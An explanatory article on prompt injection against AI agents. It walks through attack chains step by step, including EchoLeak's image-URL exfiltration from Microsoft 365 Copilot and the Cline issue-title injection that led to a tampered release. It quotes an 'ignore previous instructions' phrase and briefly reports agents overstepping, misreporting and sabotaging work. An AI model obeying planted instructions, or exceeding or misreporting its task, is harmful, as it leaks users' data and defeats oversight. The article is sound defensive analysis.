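# Security breaches caused by AI systems acting on untrusted inputs

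## How an AI system comes to act on a stranger's instructions

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone gets an AI system to follow instructions that the attacker has no right to give. Often the attacker only has to send an email, post a comment or publish a web page, and wait for an AI system with access to someone else's data to process it. The attacker doesn't need to break into a computer or steal a password. The term dates from 2022, when most such systems could only write text and a successful attack usually resulted in an embarrassing reply. Companies have since connected these systems to mailboxes, private files and programs that act on the outside world, so an attack can now result in theft.

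An AI system can also leak or destroy data with no attacker involved, because it misread what its user wanted or went further than the user had allowed. From the outside, such an incident can look much like an attack, and telling the two apart requires some understanding of how these systems work.

### Models, tools and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and writes by repeatedly computing a likely next token and adding it to the text. Companies train models further on text laid out as conversations, so that the continuation reads like a helpful assistant's reply.

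On its own, a model can only write text. It becomes an AI agent when a developer connects it to tools, which are programs that search a mailbox, fetch a web page, run code or send a message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes the process. A message near the start of the conversation lists the tools and explains how to call each one. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. The tool runs, the application adds the result to the end of the conversation, and the model continues from the whole conversation, perhaps calling another tool, until it writes a marker that ends its turn. The model writes only the request, which ordinary software carries out with whatever access the user has granted.

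Partway through a task, the conversation contains the developer's standing rules, the user's request, the model's own earlier output and tool results. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what the model receives as "a single continuous stream of tokens". Developers mark the source of each stretch of text with role tags, short labels such as "user" or "tool", which are also meant to show how much authority the text has. In OpenAI's ordering, the company's own rules outrank the developer's, and the developer's outrank the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority, so the model should take information from them but ignore any orders they contain, unless someone with authority has said otherwise.

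That describes how a model should behave, but nothing in the model's architecture forces it to, because the tags are tokens like any others. Training has to teach the model to treat text after a tool tag differently from text after a user tag, and Ye and colleagues argue that models do not reliably track the difference. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully match this description.

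Users often want a model to act on text that a tool brings back, so training models never to do so would make them less useful. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to carry out the security steps on a page of the company's internal wiki. The user has given that page some authority, and an assistant that refused to follow it could not do the job. But if an intruder has added an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication, the assistant should stop and ask. Whether a sentence counts as an instruction therefore depends partly on what the user meant to delegate, so labeling the text is not enough to decide it.

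### The line that databases can draw

Programmers have largely solved an older version of this problem, called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send requests to databases. Suppose a clinic's website asks a patient for a surname and pastes the answer into a ready-made SQL command that finds the records with that surname. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL meaning "or where anything at all is true" gets everybody's records, because the database reads the fragment as part of the command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap for the surname and sends the surname separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor types only as a surname to search for.

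Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. David C objects to the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database treats commands and values as different kinds of thing, but a prompt has no separate place for values, and a model only computes the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can put markers around outside text, train models to give it less weight or scan it for suspicious phrases. David C writes that all of these methods try to impose a distinction between commands and values on a technology that does not have one.

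SQL injection can be prevented outright, while defenses against prompt injection only make attacks less likely to succeed. Willison is scornful of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can reword an instruction in unlimited ways. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists SQL injection as deterministic and prompt injection as not. The same malicious email may fail one day and work the next, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a database. The paper also notes that SQL injection mostly stays inside the database, while a prompt injection can reach as far as the application's permissions allow.

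David C also suggests that nobody may ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. This is less certain than the diagnosis because it depends on how current models work, and a different design might one day keep instructions and data in separate channels. Even then, the wiki example suggests that somebody would have to decide what belongs in each channel.

### Direct and indirect injection

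In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer tells a car dealer's AI sales assistant to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for one dollar. The customer has some authority to instruct the assistant, but not to set the dealer's prices.

In indirect prompt injection, Brodt and colleagues write, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. The attacker puts instructions in content that the system will later retrieve, and may never use the system. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the recruiter, who asked only for a score, receives the recommendation that the candidate wrote.

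*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave an early description of indirect prompt injection. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the model's user. Greshake and colleagues argued that once an application retrieves outside text, processing that text becomes comparable to running a stranger's program. They supported this by demonstrating attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. When Bing Chat was open in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser, text on the current page could steer the model even if the page hid it from the human reader.

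Many of the attacks that Greshake and colleagues described as possible are now familiar. Attackers could plant instructions on a public page, where they could affect every user whose application retrieved it, or email them to a chosen person. They could also put instructions inside an image or in text that a user copies and pastes without reading. A short first instruction could tell the model to fetch a longer one from somewhere else. Assistants that read email, look up personal data and send messages could also be attacked, and could then pass the planted instructions on to other mailboxes, like a computer worm.

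Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something it was trained to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. Planted instructions may call only for something ordinary, such as an email assistant forwarding an email. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is unlikely to stop this, because the problem is who made the request.

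### The confused deputy

Security researchers have known about that fault for decades. Norm Hardy named it in his 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's staff had given a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics on its use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging notes, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging notes replaced the billing records.

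Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its home directory, and could not keep them apart. An initial fix let the program declare which authority it was using for each request, but some applications needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user who could not write to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

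An AI agent is a deputy in the same position. It acts with its user's access and reads text from people who don't have that access. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", because the remedies for ordinary programs assume that a program can be made to identify on whose behalf it is acting. He advises limiting the damage, and passes on one rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to search the company's mailbox, because the stranger would not be allowed to.

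### Three conditions for theft

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together create the danger of data theft: an agent has access to private data, it processes untrusted content, and it can send data out, which security researchers call exfiltration. Untrusted content here means any text or image from someone with no authority over the task.

Imagine Ruth, who runs a small letting agency and has an assistant that can read her mailbox and send mail in her name.

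1. An attacker emails Ruth a question about a flat. Underneath, in white letters on a white background, is a paragraph asking her assistant to find messages with bank details and forward them to an outside address.
2. The next morning Ruth asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail. She has not opened the attacker's message.
3. The assistant calls its mail-reading tool, and the application adds the unread messages to the conversation, white paragraph included. Untrusted content now sits in the same sequence of text as Ruth's request.
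4. The model writes a search for "bank details". The application runs it with Ruth's access, and the tenants' private messages join the conversation.
5. The model writes a call to the sending tool, with the attacker's address and the tenants' messages. The application sends the email, and Ruth gets her summary.

Developers train models to ignore instructions like those in the white paragraph, and the model might well do so. If it follows them instead, every other part of the system has still worked as designed.

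Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes a similar imaginary assistant and removes one condition at a time. If Ruth's assistant reads mail only from people she trusts, the white paragraph never enters the conversation and the attack stops at step three. But a letting agency depends on enquiries from strangers, and messages from a trusted sender's hijacked account would still get through. To remove the private data, Ruth could give the assistant a separate mailbox containing only new enquiries. Even if the model then follows the planted instructions exactly, it will find nothing to steal. To remove the means of sending data out, she could restrict the assistant to approved addresses or approve each draft herself. The search in step four still happens, but the results aren't sent to the attacker.

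This last remedy is harder to apply than it sounds, because email is only one way for data to get out. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link. An image address can end in a tenant's account number, which the attacker's server records when the application requests the image. Human approval is also imperfect because, as Meta acknowledges, people click through warnings.

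Meta also widens the third condition from sending data out to changing anything. Willison's version concerns theft, but an attacker may be content with damage. An assistant that cannot send messages can still delete Ruth's tenancy records if it has the right tool. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. An agent can switch from one pair to another during the session. For example, it might search the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens any internal files. An agent that follows the rule can still go wrong, and Meta says the rule does not deal with an agent's own mistakes.

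### When there is no attacker

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of safeguards for the company's programming agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, including overeager behaviour, honest mistakes and prompt injection. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a password or access key it happened to find. An agent that makes an honest mistake has the facts wrong, as when it deletes something it takes for a disposable test copy but that other people are relying on. In prompt injection, planted instructions redirect the agent to an attacker's task, as when a file contains an instruction to post secret keys to a web address "for validation".

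The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic gave no example of this and wrote that it did not see it in practice at that point, although its examples of the other causes came from a log of real incidents. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation set in a fictional AI laboratory, where a model secretly disabled part of an experiment it had objected to and reported that the run had succeeded.

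Obeying a stranger and overstepping for the user are different failures, and calling both "over-helpful" obscures the difference. Ruth's assistant forwarded her tenants' bank details because it acted on the wrong person's request. Suppose instead that Ruth asks it to settle a disputed repair bill, and it sends the plumber her full bank statement to prove that she has paid. Here the assistant is acting for the right person but doing more than she authorised. Screening her incoming mail for planted instructions would not prevent this second failure. A clearer agreement about what the assistant may disclose would help, but it would not reliably stop an attacker whose text can make the assistant ignore the agreement.

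A rough test is to ask whether the action would still have happened without the stranger's text, but the answer is not always clear. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user gives an assistant her income and social security number and asks whether she qualifies for a tax credit. The assistant finds a web page that recommends checking at a web address containing both figures. If it opens that address, it may hand her details to whoever runs the site. OpenAI classes this as blindly following embedded instructions. That is accurate, but the page also offered an apparent way to do what the user had asked, and an agent less inclined to complete the task might have looked elsewhere. This distinction matters more to anyone trying to stop the agent from attempting the action than to someone building a last line of defence. Anthropic notes that the remedy in all four cases is to block the action, whatever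 produced it.

"Misaligned" is more ambiguous than "over-helpful" because specialists use it in two senses. In Anthropic's list of four, it means having a goal of one's own. Lynch and colleagues use "agentic misalignment" in much the same way, for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. In September 2026, however, Anthropic applied the word to models that had broken into outside systems during tests, even though it found no evidence that they had goals beyond the assigned task. One of the faults it identified was recklessness, "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

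Both uses are defensible. A driver who runs over a pedestrian while hurrying to deliver a parcel has no secret agenda, but few would say the driver's priorities were in order. However, whether a misaligned model caused a given breach depends on which sense is meant, and recklessness overlaps with what the earlier list calls overeager behaviour. OpenAI's category of "misaligned goals" is broader still, and includes an assistant that misunderstands its task and one that follows malicious instructions hidden in a website. The theft of Ruth's tenants' bank details was therefore a case of misaligned goals under OpenAI's definition, but not under Anthropic's list of four.

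## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an email that could make an assistant leak files

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security startup, found that a stranger could take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing one of its users. Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It could not send email on its own, unlike Ruth's imaginary assistant, whose email tool made the theft easy. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw before listing it publicly as CVE-2025-32711 in June.

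*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the fullest first-hand account. Itay Ravia, one of the discoverers, goes through the attack one safeguard at a time. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later reconstructed the attack from published material. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments, so their paper offers useful analysis but does not independently confirm Aim's findings.

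### Getting the email in front of the model

When an employee asks Copilot a question, a search system looks through the material the employee can access, including their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds the relevant passages to the conversation. Outsiders cannot use a company's Copilot, but they can email the company's employees, and Copilot searches those emails too.

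The attacker's email still has to turn up in a search. Ravia did not know how Microsoft had built its search system, so he reasoned from a common design. In that design, software turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts a question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email on one subject would come up only when somebody asked about that subject. Aim's researchers therefore wrote a long email in many sections, each covering a routine office matter such as leave or staff onboarding and containing the same planted instructions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but he doesn't say how often.

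Suppose an employee asks Copilot how much parental leave the company offers. The search returns the company's policy and a section of the stranger's email. Microsoft's first safeguard here was a classifier trained to detect planted instructions and keep them from the model. The email got past the classifier because the researchers had phrased it as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system. Ravia thinks such messages are inherently hard to catch, though not impossible. Honest colleagues also send emails asking people to gather information, and developers have few good collections of real attacks to train a classifier on.

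The model now had the employee's question, the company's documents and the attacker's email in one conversation, and it followed the instructions in the email. It picked out the most sensitive information in the conversation and added it to the end of a web address the attacker controlled. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot left it out of the answer.

### Getting the data out

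Aim's researchers first had Copilot present this web address as a link, which would have sent the data to the attacker's server if the employee clicked it. Microsoft had a second safeguard, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers. But the filter missed some of the less common ways to write a link in the formatting language Copilot uses, so the attack worked with one click.

To remove the need for a click, they replaced the link with an image, which a browser requests as soon as it displays the page. A third safeguard, the page's content security policy, lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's site was not on the list, so the browser blocked the request.

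But the list included several of Microsoft's own services, and some of them fetch other web addresses on request. The researchers found such a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that didn't require an invitation. The employee's browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address. The attacker's server recorded that request, including the secret at the end of the address.

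This made EchoLeak a zero-click attack, one that needs no action from the victim beyond normal use of the product. The employee did not have to open the email, but did have to ask Copilot something. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes this somewhat differently, with Copilot scanning a user's email in the background. According to both Ravia and Reddy and Gujral, the email has no effect until a question causes Copilot to retrieve it.

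The attack could expose only what the conversation contained. Ravia lists the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the company's systems, and details loaded at the start, such as the names of the user and the organisation. This is less than everything the employee could open, because a question about parental leave would not normally lead Copilot to fetch the company's merger plans. But it could still be a lot of data over a long working session. Reddy and Gujral add that the employee would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken image or link.

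Aim's description of EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind is true only if the kind is defined narrowly. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products, and Copilot met all three of his conditions for data theft. According to Aim, the earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the malicious content or let the attacker take only very limited data. EchoLeak had neither restriction. The only people known to have carried it out are the researchers who found it, although Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their title.

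### Microsoft's fix and the question of victims

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was "on the (very) high side", partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then discovered related problems in May. Aim delayed publication until June 11, when the fix was complete. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

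It is less clear exactly what Microsoft changed. Its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw as fully mitigated without explaining how. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes embedded images and the less common kinds of link from incoming outside content. They also mention reports of new options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts.

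Aim's publications conflict on whether customers could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external email, and says the default configuration left organisations at risk. Ravia wrote that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. If the page is right, a company could have protected itself, but only by giving up Copilot's help with email from clients and suppliers.

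No one is known to have had data stolen through EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected, its advisory marks the flaw as not exploited, and Aim knew of no victims. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment three days after publication, so it is unlikely to have found much that Microsoft had missed. The evidence comes largely from Microsoft, which ran the service and had an interest in reporting no thefts, and a victim would have had little reason to suspect one. Still, the researchers kept the method private until the flaw was fixed, and no evidence has emerged that anyone else found it first.

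Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores measure how easily someone could carry out an attack and how much damage it could do, so a high score doesn't mean that any damage occurred.

### Forms, uploaded files and web pages

In April 2026 another security company, Capsule Security, published similar attacks on two products that businesses use to build or run their own agents. Both attacks used forms that outsiders could fill in. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how Salesforce's Agentforce treated text in a sales enquiry form as instructions and emailed out records of other potential customers. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, text in a SharePoint form could make an agent send customer data to an attacker's address. According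 to an article on longform.social, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the suspicious behaviour in Capsule's test but did not stop the data from being sent.

Capsule reported the Copilot Studio flaw in November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on January 15, a week before publishing the official record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). According to Claw Times, Salesforce told reporters that it had "remediated the specific scenario described", and it now requires human confirmation by default before an agent acts by email. Claw Times also reports that Microsoft's patch did not fully work, but other accounts treat the flaw as fixed, and its claim may come from a misreading of Capsule's finding about the safety mechanisms.

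None of these accounts identifies a victim outside Capsule's tests, but an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, classifies the demonstrations as realised harm. This mistake would inflate any total based on such entries.

Atlassian's Rovo, an agent that works across the company's project-tracking and document software, had a simpler weakness. PromptArmor, a security firm, hid instructions in a file and had a user upload it with a request to organise some work tickets. Rovo added the contents of tickets and internal documents to a web address and opened it. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* calls this zero-click, although the user had to upload the file. The firm notes that instructions in a support ticket would also work. The attack succeeded even when an organisation had switched off web search,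 because that setting did not disable Rovo's tool for opening web addresses. PromptArmor reported the problem on May 23, 2026. More than two months later, Atlassian had thanked the firm and assigned a case number but had not fixed the problem, so PromptArmor published its findings. It described a demonstration and no outside victims.

Researchers at Mindgard found that a maliciously prepared project could make Kiro, Amazon's program for writing software with an agent's help, send private files from a programmer's computer to an outside server. The programmer had to open the project in a particular way and then send the agent a message, but any message would do. Amazon fixed the flaw in its January 15 update, months before it became public. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reported it in August and named no victims. Mindgard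 had previously leaked data from Kiro through an image address, much as Aim did with Copilot. In June 2026, Amazon fixed another flaw that let instructions on a web page change Kiro's settings and run commands.

In August, another security company, Adversa AI, also published a demonstration of an attack that steals Grok chat histories. If a user asked xAI's chatbot to summarise a malicious web page, the attacker could obtain the contents of their chats without a click or a warning. Adversa AI told xAI in June, but according to its *Grok chat history leak* (2026), the attack still worked on August 19, the day before publication. The company withheld the working attack text and did not report any theft from real users.

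The companies that found these flaws all sell security products or services, so they have a reason to make each discovery sound as serious as possible. But the makers of the affected software confirmed most of the flaws by fixing them. The companies' tests are good evidence that the attacks worked, but they show little about how often criminals attempt them.

### What a patch leaves in place

Gruss argued in 2025 that EchoLeak came from a design flaw and would return in other forms, because agents use trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'". On his account, closing the route through Teams prevents one attack but leaves the model just as likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email. Brodt and colleagues similarly argue that individual jailbreaks become less effective as companies update their models, but the underlying weakness remains.

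Copilot's later history is the best test of this, since Microsoft had been warned and had the resources to act. *SearchLeak*, published by the security company Varonis in June 2026, describes an attack that stole data from Copilot's enterprise search after a single click. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own website with instructions written into the address, which Copilot treated as the user's request. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's software neutralised such images only after the answer was complete, by which time the browser had already started loading them. The content security policy should then have blocked the request, but it allowed requests to Bing, and Bing's image search would fetch any address it received. EchoLeak had also sent data out through an approved Microsoft service one year earlier.

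Varonis found another chain of flaws in Copilot that August, which Microsoft also patched, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. On December 3, the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three new attacks under the name ReLeak. Each began with an email that the victim did not need to open. One could send data out through an image address, another through a link to a saved file, and the third through code that Copilot ran, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The environment running that code was supposed to block outgoing traffic but did not. Microsoft patched the three between September 17 and November 15.

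The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "campaign" to steal data from victims, but Cato knew of no use of the attacks outside its own research. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made", as quoted in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

This record supports Gruss, with the qualification that SearchLeak depended on two ordinary web programming errors. Developers have long known how to remove errors of these kinds, so Microsoft can fix them permanently. But it has not fixed the model's tendency to act on text from the wrong person, which makes every remaining programming error in the software around the model more dangerous.

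Microsoft accepts much of this. In an article published the month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) described indirect prompt injection as an inherent risk of current language models. Its guidance for other developers goes further, advising them to assume that such attacks are inevitable and to design systems that contain them. The company answers its critics by arguing that a product can be safe even if its model sometimes follows injected instructions.

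Microsoft divides its defences into two types. Probabilistic defences make an attack less likely to work. They include classifiers like the one EchoLeak got past, and spotlighting, Microsoft's way of marking outside text, such as by putting a special character between all the words. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack fails, whatever the model does. Examples are limits on which files Copilot can open, and the rule that users must press send on emails Copilot drafts in Outlook. Microsoft compares this approach with ordinary software security, where engineers assume that some programming errors will remain and add protections that stop attackers from exploiting them.

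The attacks on Copilot provide some support for this approach. Varonis notes that SearchLeak needed all three of its weaknesses, so fixing any one of them would have stopped the attack. Aim's researchers spent about three months examining Copilot, and their first two routes needed a click or an accepted invitation. An attacker looking for easy money might well give up and send an ordinary phishing email instead. Adversa AI also tried its technique on Google's Gemini, to get answers the model would normally refuse, and its success rate there fell sharply over the summer of 2026, though not to zero.

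But several layers of defence can add less protection than they seem to. If three defences each stopped nine attacks in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would succeed. That figure applies to an attacker who sends a fixed message and hopes it gets through. Aim's researchers instead worked on one safeguard until they got past it, then started on the next. For an attacker who can do that, each extra layer adds to the total work instead of dividing the chance of success by ten. The attacker also does most of the work only once. After finding a working chain, they can send the same email to thousands of companies until someone notices, and CISA's entry for EchoLeak lists the attack as automatable.

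Deterministic defences don't have this problem if they cover every route by which data can leave, and so far they have not. Microsoft wrote in the same 2025 article that it blocked a leak through images reported by Johann Rehberger, an outside researcher, and looked for variants, as it says it does with every reported flaw. SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks later used image addresses. Copilot Studio has a similar history. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack that made an agent email out customer records. Microsoft fixed the flaw within two months, but Capsule later achieved much the same result through a form.

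Reddy and Gujral predict which defences would stop each stage of an attack like EchoLeak. They expect strict limits on outgoing requests, and human approval, to stop the zero-click transfer, but they do not expect labelling outside text to stop it. These are informed guesses, because they ran no tests, although their paper refers at one point to "our tests". The guesses do fit what happened in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, where the last defence to fail was a list of approved sites with a gap in it.

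Their more drastic proposal is for Copilot to answer questions about internal matters from internal documents alone, and to use email from outside only when the user asks for it. The employee who wanted to know about parental leave would get an answer from the company's policy, and Copilot would not read the stranger's email. This would have stopped EchoLeak without anyone having to predict how the attack would send data out. It would not protect an employee who asks Copilot to compare a supplier's email with the company's contract, because that request requires both sources in the same conversation.

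## Cline: a bug report that opened the way to a tampered software release

On February 17, 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding tool. It installed a second program on the computers of people who downloaded it. Unlike the attacks on Copilot, this one affected people outside a researcher's test. It probably began three weeks earlier with a bug report containing instructions for the AI agent that sorted Cline's incoming reports, although nobody has published direct proof.

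The main first-hand accounts are *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (who publishes as adnanthekhan), and Cline's *Post-mortem*. *Clinejection* describes the flaw Khan found and his failed attempts to warn Cline about it. The *Post-mortem* covers the tampered release and the company's mistakes.

### The agent that sorted bug reports

Cline's developers keep their code in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss software. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, a bug report or request with a title and a description. On December 21, 2025, the developers added a workflow, an automated job that GitHub runs on a temporary machine, to give new issues a first response. The workflow ran Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, whenever anyone opened an issue. Anthropic's software normally checks that the person triggering the model has permission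 to change the repository, but Cline's developers had switched that check off.

The agent could read, write and edit files, search the web, fetch pages and run any command in a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. In the repository itself, it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. According to Khan, the only secret it could directly reach was the key used to bill its use of Claude.

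The workflow pasted each issue's title into the middle of the developers' prompt, so a stranger's words reached the model as part of the user's message. Even a model that tracked role tags perfectly would have had little more than the word "Title" to mark where those words began.

Khan tested this in his own copy of the repository. He wrote an issue title that resembled an error message and that told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. Claude installed it in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. A package can contain a script that runs during installation, so Claude had no chance to examine the attacker's code first.

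### From the bug tracker to the publishing keys

This gave an attacker control of a temporary machine with few rights. The attacker could reach another machine through GitHub's cache, which stores files so that jobs don't have to download the same components each time. The issue-sorting job shared this cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the issue-sorting job could replace the genuine files with altered ones. The nightly job would then load these and run the attacker's code on a machine that held Cline's publishing keys.

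Cline's keys for publishing test versions could also publish its production version, although test keys should be more limited. Two marketplaces for code-editor extensions tie each key to a publisher, so the same key works for everything that publisher releases. On npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, a key can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for its test and production versions.

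Khan reported all this on January 1, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He emailed again a week later, messaged Cline's chief executive on January 18 and tried a last time on February 7, when he received a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong npm key. Staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active keys because it did not display the exposed one.

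The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had obtained keys for npm and OpenVSX, one of the extension marketplaces, and that both still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on February 11 that it had replaced every key and that users did not need to do anything. After the tampered release, Cline admitted to Khan that it had been wrong about the npm key. It still maintains that it replaced the OpenVSX key on February 9, which would mean the correspondent was wrong that this key still worked.

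### What the release did

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the surviving key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline compared it with the previous release and found that the program was byte-for-byte identical. Apart from the version number, the only change was an added command that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the same computer. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, and the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describe this command. Cline's extensions for code editors, which Khan had worried about most because they had millions of installations, were not affected.

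Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the tampered one as deprecated seven minutes later. The tampered version had been the current one for just under eight hours.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. News reports have repeated the figure, but it does not measure how many people were affected, because companies' build machines download packages automatically and one person may install the same version several times. The only other measure is vaguer. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (The Hacker News).

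How much harm this did depends on how risky OpenClaw is. Cline calls it a legitimate program that poses no security risk. Likhith calls it dangerous to install on someone's machine without asking, because it has wide access to files and commands and keeps running in the background. He also cites a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the added command fetched the latest version, which by mid-February should have included the fix. Neither account describes an attacker taking control of an installed copy. Cline also says that nobody accessed user data, but the checks it lists covered its own releases and source code and could not have shown what happened on users' computers.

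Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after publication. Cline's earlier releases had come from an automated process that leaves a verifiable record of where each package was built, but someone had published this one by hand. Cline had left in place a key that could bypass the safer, automated process.

### How well the evidence connects the two events

Cline explains how an attacker could have used an issue title to get the publishing keys, but does not show that anyone did so to publish the tampered release. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the key was stolen.

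The best evidence comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue, number 8904, which an account called "glthub-actions" had opened early on January 28. (The second letter is a lowercase L, which makes the name look like GitHub's own.) Its title was an instruction for Claude to install a helper package from an address that led to code the account controlled. Within about five minutes, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". The original wording closely followed Khan's experiments, which he had left visible in a public test repository. Someone watching his account could have found the attack there while he was still waiting for Cline to reply.

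Khan also reported that Cline's nightly publishing jobs failed between January 31 and February 3 in an unusual way that matches the traces left by a cache-tampering tool he had released. He wrote that the intruder's way in was "unclear", though the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious candidate.

Together with the anonymous email, this makes a strong circumstantial case. But none of the three sources includes a log of Claude running the command on January 28, or anything that directly ties the owner of that account to the person who published version 2.3.0. Bargury is highly confident that they were the same person, but somebody else could have stolen the key by the same route, or the thief could have passed it on. The planted instructions are the best explanation for the theft, but their role in it is inferred.

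Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug hunter making a point. The same account had just tried a different technique on a New Relic repository, which Bargury says was set up for researchers to test. The added program was also harmless enough to suggest a demonstration, though one carried out on other people's computers without their permission.

### The one step that needed the model

If the reconstruction is right, Claude had to do just one thing the attacker wanted, which was to run the install command. The rest depended on decisions by Cline's staff, and different decisions at several points would have prevented the release:

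- An agent limited to reading files and commenting on issues could not have run the command, however thoroughly the title had fooled it.
- If the nightly job had not used the shared cache, the attacker would have got little more than the key for using Claude.
- Cline had Khan's report for nearly four weeks before anyone opened issue 8904.
- Deleting the right npm key on February 9 would have stopped the release even after the theft.

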